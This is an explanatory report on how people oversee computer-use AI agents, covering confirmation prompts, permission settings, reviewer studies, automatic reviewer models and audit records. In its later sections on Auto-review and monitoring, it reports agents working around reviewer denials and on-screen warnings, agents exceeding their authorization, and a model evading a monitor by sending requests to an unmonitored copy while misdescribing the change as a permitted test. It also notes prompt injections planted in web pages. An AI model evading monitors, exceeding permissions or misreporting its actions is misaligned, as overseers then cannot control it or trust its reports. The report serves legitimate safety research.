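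| Codex on a Mac, June 2026 | Asks for each program, and the user can choose "Always allow" | May ask before sensitive or disruptive actions | Administrator sign-in and the Mac's security prompts |
| Claude Code on a Mac, May 2026 | Asks for each program in each session | No list of actions that always need one | Trades on trading platforms |

OpenAI lets cloud browser users change the default. With "Auto approve," ChatGPT checks a site's address and asks only if it seems unsafe. With "Always allow," ChatGPT opens every site, which OpenAI advises against. A user can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting.

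The entries for dots come from OpenAI's help pages as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article from a security news site. Operator refused to make bank transfers, while a dot asks the user to take over and make them.

Unlike Operator, dots can start work without a request, so the user's approval can decide whether a task goes ahead at all, as well as how it ends. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy, then starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users define what dots can do on their own through a feature called Custom Rules, and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts.

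Claude Code limits what the agent can do by type of program:

- In browsers and trading platforms, Claude can only look.
- In terminals and programming editors, it can click but not type.
- In all other programs, it has full control.

Anthropic also adds a warning to the approval prompt for programs with broad reach. For example, the prompt for Finder, the Mac's file manager, includes a warning that the program can read or write any file.

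Limits like these have an advantage over confirmations. If the harness enforces them, as Anthropic's description implies, Claude can't place a trade through the screen even if it fails to recognize that the trade needs approval. But they are crude, since full control of a mail program covers opening a message, deleting it and replying to everyone on the list.

None of the pages on these products describes an enforced watch mode. A cloud browser can keep working after the user turns off their phone, which would be impossible if someone had to watch it. OpenAI advises Codex users to stay present for tasks involving payments, passwords or security settings, but leaves the choice to them.

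The rules can also depend on how the agent reaches a service. ChatGPT may move the budget review through a direct connection to the calendar instead of the calendar's website. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, from about late August 2026, describes four settings for such connections:

- "Always ask" requires approval for reading as well as for making changes.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
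- "Allow low-risk actions" lets it make some changes without asking.
- "Allow all actions" removes the approval prompts for everything the connection supports.

A user who has chosen the last setting for the calendar might see no prompt, while a similar change made through the website could require confirmation. ChatGPT usually chooses the route, so the user may not know which rules apply until the task is under way.

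### Why approving a site doesn't approve an action

In OpenAI's cloud browser, a user who allows a site still has to review important actions there. Actions on the same site can have very different consequences. A user who allows an agent to use a shoe shop's site may only want it to compare prices, but the site also lets signed-in customers change the delivery address, buy a gift card or delete the account.

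An online shop can't tell which of an agent's actions the user approved. Chen, Liu and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system uses to carry it out. The model selects a click, and the shop processes it with the signed-in customer's permissions.

Automatically approving web addresses has a similar limit, because a well-known shop can have a safe address and still display a customer review that contains a prompt injection.

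Since December 2, 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to some websites with the user's saved passwords, if the user approves. Xcelcor points out that this one approval also covers later visits, until the session expires.

Suppose the user approves a login on Monday so that the dot can buy shoes. On Friday, the dot can return to the same account without asking again, to look for a price drop, and it can also see the user's address and past orders. The user may be happy with that. If the shop has saved the user's card details, the dot only has to ask the user to confirm the payment before it makes a second purchase.

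If a user saves a card in Grok Bot's vault, the agent can fill it in at checkout without a separate approval each time. xAI advises users who want to approve every payment not to save the card.

An "Always allow" button turns a single approval into a lasting rule. In Codex, the rule covers a whole program. In Grok Bot, it covers actions similar to the one the user approved, and the automatic review decides what counts as similar. For connected apps, OpenAI doesn't offer the button when an action requires additional safety review. OpenAI also warns that tightening an app's permission doesn't disconnect the app, so a user who wants to end access has to disconnect the account.

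### What a confirmation should show

A confirmation request is useful only if it gives the user enough information to notice a mistake. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator had selected every email under a label for GitHub notifications, told the user it was about to delete them, and asked whether to proceed. The message left out the number of emails and whether the user could recover them. A user who expected 20 emails might have stopped the agent on learning that there were 2,000.

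For the shoes, a good request would be: "Should I place this order at shop.example? It's for one pair of running shoes, size 42, shipped to your home address. Your card ending in 4417 will be charged $118.40, including shipping. The shop will receive your name, address and phone number. You can cancel until the order ships."

Each part helps the user catch a different mistake:

- The site's address can reveal an imitation of the real shop.
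- The recipient or delivery address shows who will get the message, money or goods. Operator once sent an email to the wrong person, and this line would have given the user a chance to notice.
- The item and amount show what the user is committing to. Operator also ordered the wrong food.
- The list of data shows what the agent is about to disclose, which may be more than the task needs.
- The last line tells the user how carefully to check, since a mistake they can cancel tomorrow deserves less attention than a permanent one.

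When an agent asks to change existing data, it should also show the old value beside the new one. "Move the budget review from Thursday 3 pm to Thursday 4 pm?" is easier to check than "Save changes to the event?"

As of November 2026, Grok Bot's approval cards come closer to this than Operator's requests did. They show the proposed operation and its inputs, and some carry a warning that the user can't undo the action, that it changes security settings, or that it shares data outside the chat. xAI tells users not to approve an action if they can't identify its target or effect, and to ask for a plain explanation or a draft instead.

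Asking also lengthens the time between the agent's check and its action. If the user answers after 20 minutes, the price of the shoes the agent was about to buy may have gone up. The agent should check the details again before it pays, and ask again if any have changed.

### Stopping an agent partway

A user who notices a mistake between confirmations needs a way to interrupt the agent. In Claude Code, pressing Esc anywhere on the Mac aborts the current action. Claude Code keeps that key press from reaching other programs, so a prompt injection can't use it to close a dialog box. Codex users can stop a task or take over the computer at any time.

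Dots often work where users can't see them, so users need a different way to control them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a new activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background tasks. Xcelcor adds that users can pause the dot itself from a menu in its profile.

These controls stop further actions but don't undo what the agent has already done. They also depend on the user's reaction time. If an agent acts every 4 seconds and the user needs 5 seconds to notice a mistake and press Esc, the agent will take at least one more action in that time.

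A Grok Bot approval request that comes from a chat message has no time limit. One that comes from background work expires after 30 minutes if the user doesn't answer, and the agent doesn't take the action. This is the safer default, although the user may return to find the work unfinished. If the user refuses a request, the agent won't try that action again until the user sends another message.

### How often an agent should ask

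Developers disagree about how many actions need approval. Mistral's agent, Work, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. Grok Bot runs most actions without asking, and a review model picks out those that need approval.

The case for frequent confirmation is that the user often has information the agent lacks. The user may know about a doctor's appointment on a hidden calendar, or that a colleague has changed jobs and shouldn't receive the budget. A broad rule like Mistral's also requires less judgment from the agent, because recognizing that a click will change something is easier than predicting whether the change will matter.

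Asking takes the user's attention and delays the task. If each request takes 15 seconds to read and answer, 200 of them take 50 minutes. Waiting for the user to respond can add more time than the reading does. GPT-6 Astra needs an estimated 40 minutes for a long desktop task, and waiting 10 minutes for each of five answers would more than double that. Fox News blamed confirmations for ChatGPT agent taking minutes or hours over complex tasks, though the agent's own work must account for part of that time.

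A simple calculation can help decide when a question is worth asking. Asking pays off if

$$p \cdot c \cdot L > k$$

An agent should ask when $pcL > k$, where $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $c$ is the chance that the user notices the mistake if asked, $L$ is the loss from the mistake, and $k$ is the cost of the interruption. Suppose 5 percent of purchases are wrong, the user notices 80 percent of mistakes, and returning the wrong shoes costs $20 in time and postage. A question then saves an average of $0.80. Fifteen seconds of the user's time costs about $0.21 at $50 an hour, so the agent should ask. Moving an email to the wrong folder might cost only $0.50 to fix. At the same rates, a question would save an average of $0.02, which is less than the interruption costs.

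If agents become more accurate, fewer questions will pass this test. If an agent made mistakes in only 0.5 percent of purchases, asking about the shoes would save $0.08, less than the interruption costs. Asking about a $5,000 transfer would still save $20 on average if the money couldn't be recovered. This supports asking less often about routine actions but continuing to ask about large or permanent ones.

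Users can also answer some questions in advance. xAI suggests stating in the original request what the agent may do and where it must stop, for example by asking it to draft a budget change but telling it not to apply the change. Such an instruction takes a few seconds to write and can cover a whole night's work.

The calculation assumes that mistakes happen by chance. An attacker who plants a prompt injection will target the actions that can cause the largest losses, so a low average error rate can understate the risk of making a payment or sending a message that contains private data. The agent should keep asking the user before taking those actions, even when its record on ordinary tasks is nearly perfect.

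## Can people tell from what they are shown whether the agent did the right thing?

A user who approves an action still has to find out whether the agent carried it out correctly. In experiments, people often missed mistakes in finished work, even when they had a record of every step and felt sure of their judgment.

### What each view leaves out

Suppose the budget review is a weekly meeting, and the user wants to move only this Thursday's to 4 pm. The agent moves the whole series by mistake. Agents' interfaces can show their work in five main ways:

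| View | What the user gets | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | The agent's screen as it works | Anything that happens while the user looks away, and changes the agent makes without the screen |
| Step list | A description of each action, often with a reason | Effects the agent didn't notice |
| Summary | The agent's answer, or its account of the result | Choices the agent made without mentioning them |
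| Final screenshot | The last page the agent had open | Changes on other pages |
| Activity history | Past tasks, sometimes with the pages visited | Whether the result is still in place |

The user could catch the error in the live view only by watching at the moment the agent chose "all events" instead of "this event." The step list might contain only "Saved the new time," which would be true in either case. The final screenshot would show this Thursday's meeting at 4 pm, as the user expected, and the mistake would be visible only in later weeks.

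A live view can also miss work done outside the browser. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge, and a change made through one of those connections may never appear on a web page the user could watch.

Sometimes the view is faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI warned that the cloud browser's final screenshot could occasionally appear blank even though the task had succeeded. It told users to check the linked source or result before trying again. A user who saw the blank image, thought the task had failed and tried again might have sent a business the same request for a quote twice. On iPhones, a task could also appear paused after the user had approved an action.

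The opposite mistake is to assume that an approved action succeeded. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on November 13, 2026, lets a dot pay with a saved card once the user approves. The *ChatGPT release notes* warn that approval alone doesn't confirm an order and advise users to check the merchant's confirmation.

When users of the now-withdrawn ChatGPT agent deleted a chat for privacy, they also lost the screenshots OpenAI kept with it, which were evidence of what the agent had done.

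### Errors people missed in Magentic-UI

The most detailed evidence on people reviewing a screen-using agent comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026), which reports three studies with 12 participants each. Eight people took part in both of the first two, so there were 28 in all. They all worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with AI agents.

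The agent was Microsoft Research's Magentic-UI, which can use a browser, run code and handle files. Its interface shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, the live browser, screenshots linked to individual steps, and a final answer.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time:

- Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online shopping cart.
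- Find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site and save them to a file.
- Work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

Participants could change the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

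In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart had only two. A glance at the cart would have shown the mistake.

The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

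Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or read further only if something seemed wrong. But an estimated ticket price can look as plausible as a real one. Participants also found the full record long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust the answer anyway.

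### Three shorter records

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to condense the record:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes connected by arrows.
- The citation design was a short written account, with key phrases linked to screenshots.
- The specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, with screenshots for each point.

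Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the full record. Two of the three answers for each design were wrong.

| Design | Right judgments on wrong answers | Right judgments on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 91.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52.2% | 83.3% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65.2% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

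The specification did best but took longest. The comparison is weak because each design had its own three tasks, which may have differed in difficulty, and because the gap between 39.1 and 65.2 percent is a difference of only six judgments. The times include thinking aloud and typing answers.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can easily give that impression, because it may show that the agent opened the aquarium's price page but not that it then guessed one of the prices.

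The list of assumptions reminded people of other choices the agent could have made. But several participants found the specification confusing without an account of what the agent had done, and they opened the full record more often than with the other designs.

### More confidence without more errors found

The third study added the specification to the full record. Selecting a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red X meant the evidence contradicted it.

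Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. The participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

| Measure | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
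| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants made only 2 more right judgments out of 48 with the new display than with the standard interface. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The difference came from two correct answers that they rejected with the standard interface. Participants therefore found no more errors with the new display, but it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

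Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed. They prepared the displays by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if the claim was false. A display based on independent checks might do better.

With 12 participants, all these effects are uncertain. The plausible range for the time saved on caught errors includes no saving, and the range for the increase in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, where people might therefore miss more errors.

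What a miss rate like this means in practice depends on how often the agent is wrong. If a share $e$ of its results are wrong, and a reviewer accepts a share $m$ of those along with every correct result, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

$$\frac{e\,m}{e\,m + (1 - e)}$$

In the study, the miss rate $m$ was 11/24, or about 46 percent. If an agent gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong, review would lower the share of wrong results among those accepted to about 5 percent. If it gets 60 percent wrong, as the best agents roughly do on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, about 41 percent of the accepted results would still be wrong. The miss rate on such long tasks could be quite different, since participants in the study checked answers to fairly short questions.

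### Silent and visible mistakes

People may check less carefully when nothing appears to be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) studies this with coding agents. It begins with interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. They said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been right before. Some did this deliberately, while others realized only later that they had stopped paying attention, including one whose AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

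The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. Each person received two results of each kind:

- Correct code that passed the tests provided.
- Code with a silent defect, which violated a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the tests.
- Code with a visible defect, which failed the tests and came with a comment exposing the problem.

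Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39 percent), even though they knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They readily identified the visible defects, which is unsurprising because the comment exposed the problem and they couldn't move on until the tests passed.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed or failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

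Most participants did check the code, but many of their checks couldn't have exposed the defect. Of the 71 cases:

1. In 65, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests.
2. In 40, the checking addressed a risk specific to the task.
3. In 35, it produced evidence that exposed the defect.
4. In 30, the participant recognized what the evidence meant.
5. In 26, the participant then fixed the defect. Participants fixed two more in other ways.

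In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then resolved 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Feedback on past mistakes may help people review, although practice could also explain some of the improvement.

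The effect of seeing the agent fail may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, users would be least likely to notice a mistake after a run of good results, which is what a reliable agent usually produces.

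Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Outside the laboratory, people have to fit checking into a working day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers described four forms of oversight:

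- A priori control means setting limits before the task, such as listing files that the agent must never delete.
- Co-planning means working out the plan with the agent and dividing the task into parts.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent and intervening if necessary.
- Post hoc review means checking the finished work.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely watched an agent live. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Intervening partway didn't always help. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

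Reviewing finished code was also tiring. The developers hadn't written it and found it harder to follow than their own. Whenever they asked for a correction, they had to review the code again, because the agent might have changed something else.

To save time, they treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's output and explanations for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

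These shortcuts are understandable, but relying on tests would have missed every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, because those defects were designed to pass the tests. Users who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects also do the least checking where they would have the most trouble noticing a mistake.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. Most were experienced programmers, and cost hardly affected how they used agents. Other users probably find oversight harder, but the interviews can't show by how much.

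### What carries over from code to screens

Coding agents and computer-use agents leave different kinds of evidence. Code stays in a file, where a developer can compare the old and new versions line by line and test it repeatedly before anyone uses it. An agent that works in a web account usually changes live records. Many websites don't let users compare a record before and after a change, and a user can't test an order by placing it repeatedly.

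Some screen tasks are easier to check than programming tasks, because seeing that a meeting is at the wrong time takes no special skill. The 39 percent success rate with silent defects is therefore a poor predictor for screen tasks. That rate also varied widely among the programming tasks, from 8 to 75 percent.

The difficulty of judging plausible results probably does carry over to computer-use agents. In the calendar example, the final screenshot is like a passing test, because it shows that this Thursday's meeting moved but not what happened in the other weeks. Magentic-UI's users also missed errors like this. But their tasks mostly involved finding information, so there is still little evidence of how well people notice when an agent has changed the wrong record or sent the wrong message.

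### Planning together and sharing control

People can also improve the result before the agent finishes. In Magentic-UI, the user can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any time. CowPilot, a web navigation system, also lets a person and an agent work together. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of both systems in which agents performed better with human involvement than alone.

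One reason is that users know things the agent doesn't. If the plan includes "Open the budget review and change its time," the user can add "this week only" before the agent touches the calendar. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked it when the agent asked for this kind of information, and some wanted it to ask all its questions in one interruption.

But a plan can't settle everything in advance. The agent discovers only during the task that it can't find the child's ticket price. Several participants also changed what they wanted once they saw a partial or finished result, for example by adding dishes after seeing the menu.

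In tests where real users worked with agents on a benchmark called Collaborative Gym, communication errors occurred in 65 percent of cases. Another study cited in the paper found that involving users in planning didn't help them judge when to trust the agent. A review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. These findings may be compatible with the gains from shared control, because a person can help a lot when an agent often fails, but may overrule a more accurate system when it is right.

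Two agents can be almost equally accurate and still need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review for 39.2 percent of its work and the other for 29.6 percent, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. The second system may have been better at indicating which results needed attention, so reviewers spent less time on correct ones.

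### What a reviewer needs to see

A useful report on finished work should cover the result, the agent's assumptions, and anything the agent couldn't confirm. After moving the budget review, the agent might write: "This Thursday's meeting is now at 4 pm instead of 3 pm. I reloaded the calendar, and the new time is still there. I changed only this week's meeting, so next week's is still at 3 pm. The calendar sent an update to six guests. I can't see your personal calendar, so I haven't checked it for conflicts."

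Reloading the page can catch a change that the agent never saved. The sentence about next week addresses the mistake that the final screenshot would not show. The last sentence might remind the user of the doctor's appointment. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to know what the agent had failed to find, and one preferred the specification because only that design showed it.

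The agent still writes this report and may be wrong about its own work, so the report should link to evidence the agent didn't write, such as the live calendar or a shop's order email. It should also put unknown items first, so that a row of check marks doesn't distract from them. Researchers have yet to test such a report on tasks where an agent changes someone's accounts. The third Magentic-UI study is a reason for caution, since a clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

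The user's own check should give a different result if the agent has made a likely mistake. To see that the whole series had moved, the user would need to look at the following week, because Thursday would look the same either way. Like the equal charge and refund in the programming study, this check takes a few seconds once the user has thought of it.

### When watching every step is impractical

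Live watching works best for short tasks with a few important steps, especially if the result will be hard to inspect afterward. A user might watch an agent fill in a form that they can't reopen once the agent has submitted it. It works much less well in other situations:

- On long tasks, there is too much to follow. At two seconds each, reading through the 482 actions that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged on OSWorld 2.0 would take 16 minutes. Watching them live would take longer still and use up much of the time the user hoped to save.
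- On background tasks, the user may be asleep or busy. More people now have agents that work this way, because OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers on December 2, 2026, as Ortiz reports.
- When several agents work at once, one person can't watch them all. Since October 2026, GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT has been able to divide a task among several agents. According to OpenAI, users can follow their progress and open completed tasks to see what each one did.
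- In a search for information, watching shows which pages the agent opened but not which better sources it missed.

Many organizations avoid the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Longer tasks can have stopping points too, if each stage produces something the user can check quickly. For an expense claim, the agent could first list the receipts beside the matching bank charges. The user could correct that list in a few minutes, before the agent copied any mistakes into the claim. They would not need to have watched the agent search the inbox.

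## What can automatic review and records catch?

When nobody is watching an agent, a second AI model can check some of its actions before they happen. If a mistake gets through, a good record can show what went wrong and who approved it.

### How a reviewer model works

A reviewer model examines an action that the agent proposes and decides whether the harness may carry it out. OpenAI released one called Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page from May 2026, explains what happens when the agent needs to go beyond those limits:

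1. The agent asks for approval of a specific action, such as a command that uploads a file.
2. The harness sends the request to the reviewer instead of the user.
3. The reviewer reads the request and a shortened transcript, which contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can look up missing context but rarely does.
4. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason.
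5. After a denial, the harness tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. The agent must find a clearly safer action or stop and ask the user.

Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can overrule a denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping the roles of agent and reviewer separate. An agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the action. In an example from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. With manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The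 agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewer also denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an overeager agent tried to do something harmful, such as an irreversible deletion. It denied 99.3 percent of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection, but the rate was 90.2 percent when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers consider most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block. Testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

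These rates cover only the actions that reach the reviewer. In May 2026, Codex sent the reviewer requests to open a new website, but requests to control a desktop program still went to the user. OpenAI's list of reviewed actions didn't include ordinary clicks. In the calendar example, the reviewer might have checked the agent's request to open the calendar site, but not its click on "all events."

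OpenAI later adapted Auto-review for dots. To test it, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra edit records of its employees' dots so that one action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's permission. The test included 30 cases in each of six categories, including data disclosure and spending. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action.

A denial also has to change what the agent does next. In a test at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denial in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate test, where the obstacle was an access error or a policy warning from the software itself, Sol looked for a way around it 64 percent of the time and Astra 19 percent. Most of those situations were low-stakes, but the results suggest that an agent may be less likely to respect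 a warning on the screen than a denial from its own harness.

### Screenshot classifiers and reasoning monitors

Developers also use two other kinds of automatic check, which examine different things:

| Check | What it examines | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot classifier | The incoming image, for signs of an attack | Before the agent acts on the image |
| Reviewer model | The proposed action and its context | Before the harness carries out the action |
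| Reasoning monitor | The agent's written reasoning, often with its actions | Often while the agent keeps working |

A screenshot classifier might flag a page that contains instructions for the agent to forward the user's email, but it would not flag an ordinary calendar page on which the agent is about to click the wrong button. A reviewer could catch that click if the harness submitted it for review. A reasoning monitor might detect that the agent was unsure which option to choose and guessed.

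OpenAI disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which its agents went beyond what they were authorized to do. When it released Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for such behavior to all external use of the model with tools, although the system card lists an exception for one programming interface. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning, its actions, and the conversation, and can pause or end a task. But it runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

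### OpenAI's computer-use safety benchmark

In September 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal benchmark that measures how often an agent causes an unintended harmful outcome. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not listed |
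| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-review cut Sol's rate by about 80 percent and Astra's by 25 percent. Astra did better without a reviewer than Sol did with one, so the choice of model mattered more here than the added check. Astra's improvement was only 0.6 percentage points, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so it's hard to say whether the improvement was due to chance.

OpenAI selected the tasks because they were likely to make agents misbehave. The system card describes what appears to be a closely related test, set in email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, some items were easy to confuse, and the permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely.

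That test measured the effect of a confirmation policy, which gives the agent written instructions on when to ask the user, not the effect of Auto-review. With the policy, Sol's overall rate fell from 18.8 to 8.0 percent and Astra's from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell most, from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. Astra's rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it), perhaps because an agent that doesn't realize it is disclosing something has no reason to ask.

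None of these figures is a failure rate for everyday use. OpenAI chose difficult tasks, and it ran the tests in the table's first column without the confirmations its users normally get and in a simpler harness than Codex's. For a rough contrast, OpenAI also simulated how the models would continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 0.135 percent of Sol's continuations and 0.063 percent of Astra's. Those rates don't apply to screen work either, and they leave out any misbehavior the monitor missed.

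The benchmark also doesn't measure how much Auto-review hinders the user's work. A reviewer that denied every action would score 0 percent, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of these tasks the agents finished with the reviewer on.

### Why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Astra misbehaves less in these tests, but its written reasoning is a poorer guide to what it is doing. OpenAI's launch post bases the finding about its reasoning on tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. The system card also reports the same problem in tests without that instruction, mainly because Astra's reasoning is shorter and often omits the evidence a monitor needs.

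Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a complex task inside unrelated text. Monitors that could read the model's actions as well as its reasoning were much better at detecting deliberate sabotage, and a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught almost all of it. However, the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes failed to give such cases the highest priority, the level that alerts the security team.

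Choosing a button usually takes little reasoning, so a monitor that reads only reasoning may have almost nothing to examine when an agent clicks the wrong one. Auto-review doesn't read the agent's hidden reasoning, so this limit shouldn't affect it directly.

### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

A reviewer can't catch a mistake that doesn't show in the material it receives. Suppose the agent's screenshot shows only this Thursday's meeting and a Save button, while an option farther down the form is set to change the whole series. A reviewer with the same screenshot would probably approve the click on Save. A more capable reviewer might request a screenshot of the rest of the form, but it couldn't read the setting from the original one.

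Let $e$ be the share of actions that are wrong, $b$ the share of those errors that the reviewer's evidence can't reveal, and $c$ the share of the remaining errors that it catches. The share of all proposed actions that are wrong and still go ahead is

$$e\,[\,b + (1-b)(1-c)\,]$$

If 5 percent of actions are wrong and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors it can detect, 0.5 percent of actions are errors that go ahead when $b$, the share of errors invisible to the reviewer, is zero. If $b$ is 40 percent, that figure rises to 2.3 percent. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 99 percent would then lower it only to about 2.0 percent. In this illustrative case, giving the reviewer different evidence can help more than raising its catch rate, because most of the errors that get through are invisible to it.

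The most useful evidence comes from a source other than the agent's screen:

- The DOM or accessibility tree can reveal an option outside the viewport.
- The calendar's server can list every meeting in the series through a direct connection.
- A fresh copy of the page can show whether the agent saved a change.
- A shop's confirmation email or a bank record can show what the agent bought.

The first source can prevent a mistake. The server can help before and after the click. The last two mostly reveal mistakes after they happen, when there may still be time to undo them.

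The reviewer also shouldn't rely entirely on the agent's account. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model but described the change as a narrow, permitted test. A monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions didn't rate this as suspicious enough to flag.

### What a useful record contains

A record should let someone reconstruct an action without relying on the agent's memory of it. For the calendar mistake, it would need four parts:

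| Part | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A screenshot of the choice between "this event" and "all events" | What could the agent see? |
| Action | A click on "all events" at 10:42:07, with its coordinates | What did it do? |
| Authorization | The user's request to move Thursday's meeting, with no later confirmation | Who allowed it, and what did they allow? |
| Resulting state | The server's list, with every weekly meeting now at 4 pm | What changed? |

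Each part of the record is much less useful alone. For example, a successful click doesn't show that dozens of meetings moved. If the record includes the user's request, an investigator can tell that the agent exceeded it.

The authorization entry should also distinguish a person's approval from a reviewer model's. If it contains only the word "approved," the user may get the blame for a decision they never saw. The harness, not the agent, should write the record.

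### Whose click was it?

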